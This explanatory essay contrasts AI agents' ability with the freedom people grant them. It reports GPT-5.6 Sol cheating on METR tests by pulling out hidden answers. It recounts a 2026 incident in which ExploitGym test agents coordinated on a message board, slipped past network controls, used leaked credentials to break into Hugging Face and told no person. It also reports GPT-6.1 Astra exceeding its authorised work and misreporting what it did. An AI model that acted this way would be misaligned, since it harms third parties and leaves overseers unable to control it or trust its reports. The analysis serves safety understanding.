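The best-known measure of what such agents can do is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail at it.

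The time horizon is meant to measure only self-sufficiency. The model works on software tasks without human help, and nothing it does has consequences outside the test. Its score doesn't depend on how much freedom its users give it, so a developer who switches from Manual mode to bypassPermissions doesn't change the model's time horizon.

The rules of a test also matter, and they made a very large difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the company's new flagship model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included code for revealing the hidden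 tests in its intermediate submissions.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its horizon is probably below 20 hours. Excluding the five tasks on which it cheated raises the rate to 60 per cent (three out of five), which puts the horizon above 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is higher still.

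In the set model, extracting the hidden answer is performable but not permitted. The 11.3-hour figure therefore estimates what the AI model achieved within the rules, and the 270-hour figure estimates what it could get the scoring system to accept by any means. Neither figure quite measures self-sufficiency. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The 270-hour figure gives credit for finding the answer to a task, which is not the same ability as doing the work, and an employer who wanted a new program written would have no hidden answer for the model to find. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

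METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model's software abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A more precise list of forbidden actions would help, but it might also change the behaviour METR was trying to measure. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. So even a test of ability alone has to specify what is permitted, and the result holds only for those rules.

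### Five roles for the user

Newer schemes for describing AI agents try to keep ability and freedom apart. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is close to self-directedness, and they treat it as a design decision separate from capability. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

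| Level | The user's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions |
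| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can only watch it or shut it off |

One example illustrates all five levels with a single agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout. Its user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources, downloads data and returns to the user when it needs a password. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

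This adds a description of the person's work to IHMC's two dimensions, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. "Low self-directedness" would cover both an operator who plans everything and a collaborator who shares the planning, but they need different information and controls. The user can also be another AI agent.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but may have high autonomy if it works in the background all day without supervision. IHMC would treat a missing tool as a lack of ability, which is sometimes misleading because a developer may withhold a tool such as a web browser to restrict what the agent is permitted to do.

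At level 5, the top of the scale, the user cannot redirect the agent. Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode acts without approval, but its user can still interrupt it with new instructions. IHMC recommends this combination of freedom and directability, which has no obvious place in the five levels.

The proposed test of an agent's level also confuses the two things that the scheme separates. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user gets more involved in each round until the agent reaches that rate. This measures self-sufficiency, the least help the agent needs. A developer might set a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, which gives it low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' own definition. If the evaluators lift that restriction, the agent may pass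 alone and receive the highest level. If they keep it, the agent gets stuck waiting in the first round. Like METR, the evaluators would need to decide the agent's permissions before they could interpret its score.

### Four properties of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by four properties. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* is how much an agent can affect its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters. *Goal complexity* covers how far it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do. Each property has grades from 0 to 5, which together form a profile:

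| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade for autonomy, yet AlphaGo can only affect a board game. The profile captures this difference with efficacy, its main addition to IHMC's two dimensions. Efficacy is a rough guide to how much damage an agent might do, which the vacuum's table left out. A coding agent with permission to delete files is much more dangerous on a company's live server than in an isolated copy, even if its ability and permissions are the same.

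The grades don't capture this example very well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and mediated ones in which an agent affects the world only through people. A live customer database is none of these, because the agent can destroy it without moving a physical object or persuading anyone to act.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade for autonomy does not separate freedom from ability. They mention the philosophical distinction between freedom from constraints and the capacity to pursue goals without assistance, which resembles IHMC's distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency. But they adapt their grades from the levels of driving automation, which combine what a system can do by itself with how closely somebody oversees it. Their full profile separates the two better, because it records part of the system's ability under goal complexity and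 generality. They suggest measuring goal complexity partly by how long a person would need for the tasks an agent can complete, which is the idea behind METR's horizon.

People who adopt such schemes often want a single level again. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five roles to help classify the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) combines four dimensions of authority into five levels, then matches these to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

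### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give these agents. It analyses millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and others in software that customers had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the interactions and did not read the underlying data themselves.

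People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns* compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

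Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This supports reading IHMC's second claim to mean that greater autonomy calls for a different kind of coordination. Someone who intends to interrupt has to follow the work as it happens and recognise a mistake early enough to stop it, whereas an approver only needs to understand one proposed command at a time.

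The numbers have other possible explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start than those who gave up. They may also attempt harder tasks, or leave the agent working for longer in each turn, which gives them more opportunities to interrupt. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect users finding out how to change that setting.

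Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, which IHMC would call under-reliance. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The longest turns lengthened steadily, without a jump when a new model came out, so greater ability can't be the whole explanation. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

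Anthropic also contrasts these turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable, since the turns measure the agent's running time and METR's estimate measures a person's working time. METR's estimate is also the task length at which the model fails half the time. A developer who won't leave the model alone with a five-hour task may be holding back a model that isn't competent at that task, which is not under-reliance. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people should trust Claude Code with more.

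Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are evidence against the idea that more capable agents need more human attention.

### More code and thinner review

Coordination includes reviewing an agent's finished changes as well as watching it work. In most companies, a programmer submits changes as a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to the shared code, and a colleague reviews it before somebody merges it. If agents write more code, reviewers have more to read.

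*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The average number that each active developer submitted per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

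AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

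The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while approvals without comment stayed at around half.

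The total amount of human review increased even though the percentage of pull requests that a person reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares apply to the same periods, the number that a person reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

This is a real-world example of the law of stretched systems, which the blocks game could not show. Management demanded more output, so the time saved on writing code went into producing more code, which required more review.

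The study doesn't show that the lighter review did any damage. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that undid earlier changes (*reverts*). If poor coordination does more harm as machines do more, we might expect faulty code to get through and reverts to rise. Either the automated reviewers caught enough mistakes, or the damage was of a kind that these rates don't measure. He and colleagues warn that reverts and follow-up fixes don't capture all defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain later. They treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, so a gradual decline remains possible.

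The company's records are also only an indirect test of a claim about autonomy, because they show how much each developer used AI but not whether the agents ran freely or asked before each command. The pull request would be the same whether the developer approved every edit or none.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' open-source pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but that four of the five agents drew more comments. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change. The agents in the second study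 may have had simpler tasks, which would explain the faster merging but not the extra comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The difference disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may be due to a few prolific people whose work gets little review. Some of them may have worked that way before they had agents.

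### Why people still step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents doing longer jobs for the company's own researchers. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once. OpenAI says agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks. But success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

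The intervention figure doesn't show that the tasks would have failed without the interventions, because a researcher may step in to speed up the work or ask for something different. The figure also implies that agents completed a substantial minority of the successful tasks without intervention, and each of those tasks would have taken a person most of a day. An AI classifier identified the successes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

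Agents can need more steering in total even as they improve, if researchers give them longer tasks or run more of them at once. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If researchers did nothing but supervise, they could give each hour of agent work about 19 minutes of attention. But OpenAI says people also still choose research priorities and judge results.

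Whether the interventions will become unnecessary depends on the reasons for them, which OpenAI does not list. Anthropic lists them for Claude Code. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Only 5 per cent of interruptions were made to change the request. Better models should need fewer corrections, so these figures suggest that much of the interrupting makes up for things the agent can't yet do.

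When the agent stopped on its own initiative, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Greater skill won't necessarily remove these questions, because a model may be able to carry out either of two designs but lack information about which one its user would prefer. Some of the questions may be unnecessary, though, and users might have been happy to let the agent choose.

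## AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

When a coding agent stops to offer a choice between approaches, its user decides what happens next. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing instead went past the limits of their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until a week after it had ended.

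### The test and its limits

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a *flag*, a piece of data that the program protects. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

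OpenAI set three limits. It told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as failure. Network controls blocked direct internet access. Each agent had to work alone, in its own environment. The instructions worked only if the agent followed them, whereas OpenAI's computers were supposed to enforce the isolation.

Many of the tasks had no solution within these limits. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), no model has ever produced a correct answer, according to OpenAI. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Both figures can be right if models sometimes found the correct flag by a forbidden route.

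### How the agents worked together

On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them all with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They got onto the internet through the same service, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

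One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents with little working time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their scores but might help the others. The agents also developed rules that let one of them own a piece of shared work, put it on hold or veto another's plan. The rules sometimes failed, as when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. But when another agent asked the board about emailing the owner of a private dataset, a third vetoed the idea and the agent dropped it.

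The agents therefore had a good deal of the observability and directability that IHMC recommends, but only among themselves.

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. METR thinks their main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flags. They assumed that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they didn't just submit the flags. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

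The agents' motives are less certain than the numbers. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them. METR warns that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

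### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In May, during training, agents tried to get around network restrictions and left one another requests for files. An internal team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a software service as a message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

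On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator access, but the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI repaired the service, tightened the rules for using it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. After another alarm at OpenAI on 19 July, staff there found the connection to the break-in the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

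None of the agents alerted a person. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so.

### Forbidden but performable

In the 2004 model, an action is achievable only if it is possible, within the agent's ability, and permitted. The attack on Hugging Face was possible and within the agents' ability but not permitted, so it would go in the same box of the vacuum cleaner's table as cleaning the baby's bedroom. By the model's definition the attack was not achievable, even though the agents carried it out.

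The definition is still useful if "achievable" means what a machine can do within the rules. But it predicts behaviour only if the machine follows each rule or something stops it from breaking the rule. The same is true of "available" actions, those both possible and permitted. A vacuum that ignored its permissions would behave exactly like one with absolute freedom, so someone who looked only at which floors were clean could not tell whether the household had lifted its rules or the vacuum had broken them.

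The agents' abilities also changed. At first they couldn't reach the internet. Once they got past one limit, they could perform actions that had been impossible before, including some that needed several agents. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Keeping the agents apart had therefore limited what they could do as well as what they were allowed to do. A list of the actions a single agent could perform on 7 July would have left out most of the attack.

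These agents could tell that the attack was forbidden. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. When the agents sought permission, they asked one another.

### Granted and taken freedom

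IHMC's definition of self-directedness combines authority with freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum usually has both or neither, but OpenAI's agents had no authority to enter Hugging Face, and yet nobody controlled them for several days. Their self-directedness was therefore low if the term means authority but high if it means freedom from control.

Freedom that people grant a machine is different from freedom the machine takes. People can grant freedom without writing it down. The Patriot crews, for example, gave their system more freedom than the rules did by approving what it proposed, but the software didn't get around any controls. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got around controls meant to stop them.

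An owner can withdraw freedom it has granted an agent by changing a rule, but a rule change would not have stopped agents that were already breaking one. OpenAI therefore had to shut down the test and remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, while Hugging Face cut off the models' access.

The boundary between the two isn't always clear. After 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the software service to exchange messages, and they let the run continue. From then on, the staff arguably tolerated that part of the agents' freedom, although nobody had agreed to an attack on another company.

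Self-directedness depends on what people allow, so the term covers what a machine does with permission, including permission given through habit or inattention, but not what it does without permission. Using the term for both would hide whether the machine is doing what people agreed to, which is what they most need to know. A better record would list what a machine may do and, separately, how often it exceeds those limits.

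IHMC's diagram leads to a bad remedy if it is used without this second record. The agents were very capable but had been granted little freedom, which puts them in the corner for under-reliance, where the usual remedy is to give the machine more freedom. If the diagram instead shows the freedom they had taken, they belong in the top right corner, among capable and free machines that people don't understand well. That fits much better, since the people responsible could neither follow what the agents were doing nor direct them.

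The group as a whole was more self-directed than most of its members. Self-directedness includes freedom from control by other machines, and many of these agents did what other agents told them. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with the main coordinator. One agent's reasoning included the words "We should obey collective."

### Rules that need no cooperation

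The 2004 chapter by Bradshaw and colleagues answers the complaint that its model ignores disobedience. Policies were supposed to bind a software component whether or not it cooperated, so something outside the component had to enforce them. By that standard, the instruction to use only one flaw was not a policy, and neither was a developer's written request that a coding agent leave the database alone. The chapter also allows people to restrict a machine by changing what is possible for it, for example by cutting off its network access. The model therefore assumes that enforcement works, but it doesn't need to assume that machines are obedient.

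OpenAI's network controls were enforcement of this kind, and they failed too. The controls were software, and ExploitGym tests the ability to break into software, so they could hold only as long as the agents weren't good enough at the skill being tested. Shutting the study door stops a vacuum because the vacuum can't open doors, and a network barrier likewise stops only machines that can't get past it. OpenAI concluded that cutting off direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services with their own connections.

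The company now plans to use several independent barriers for each purpose. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this should help, and also why the message board was so dangerous. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 per cent

A second such barrier adds much less protection if the agents can share what they find. If every agent has to get past both barriers by itself, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 0.12 per cent. But if the first agent past a barrier can let the others through, all 1,200 can work on the second, and the chance is 0.7 × 0.7, or about 49 per cent.

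Relying on agents to follow rules would also be risky, though not hopeless. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. This is the company's own result, as METR did not assess its safeguards. Even if it is correct, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a test with tens of thousands of agents, because hundreds of them can use a single discovery.

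A few of the agents restrained themselves in July. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

Obedience and barriers can still make up for each other's weaknesses. If most agents keep to the rules, fewer of them test the barriers, and a barrier may stop some of those that don't. When both fail, people need to notice and act quickly. On 20 September an agent in training, running on another OpenAI model, got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that an alarm went off after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours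 later. The response was much faster than in July, when the barrier also failed and 11 days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alarm that led to their discovery.

### A capable model held back

OpenAI planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release at the end of September. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised work in internal tests without checking with anyone, and had failed to report accurately what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

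Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing them, so lack of ability was not why OpenAI pulled the launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

The trade-off is understandable because an obstacle may be a fault that the user wants the agent to get around or a limit that the user wants it to respect. When a download fails, the user may want the agent to try another source, but doing so breaks a rule if the company has blocked the site. OpenAI had found a similar pattern in ExploitGym, where agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Training a model not to give up can therefore make it more capable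 but worse at keeping to its permissions.

Whether OpenAI under-relied on a capable model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra depends on what counts as competence. An employer would hardly call an assistant competent if they finished every job but used other people's accounts and gave a false report afterwards. If competence includes staying within scope and reporting honestly, GPT-6.1 Astra was not yet competent enough, and shelving it was ordinary caution.

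That description is reasonable, but it combines two different things. The model got better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting their limits, so a single measure of competence could stay level while both changed. IHMC objects to autonomy levels for a similar reason. It seems clearer to say that the model had the ability and that OpenAI held it back because of its conduct.

OpenAI had to consider both what GPT-6.1 Astra could do and whether it would stop where it was told to. When JPL raised the Perseverance rover's tilt limit, it did not have to worry that the rover would ignore the new limit and climb a steeper slope.

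OpenAI could perhaps have released the model with fewer permissions. Software outside the model can block some actions and ask for approval before others, but no one can write a rule in advance for every step a long task might need. Someone who gives an agent a day's work can't watch it the way a household watches a robot vacuum's first few runs, so they rely much more on the agent's own account. If the agent misreports its work, it is harder for them to judge how much freedom to give it next.

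The decision to delay could still prove too cautious. The press reports describe the kinds of behaviour OpenAI found, but not how often they occurred or how much harm they could have done. If the breaches were rare and minor, users may have lost more from the delay than they gained in safety. OpenAI is still working on the underlying model and investigating why its behaviour got worse.
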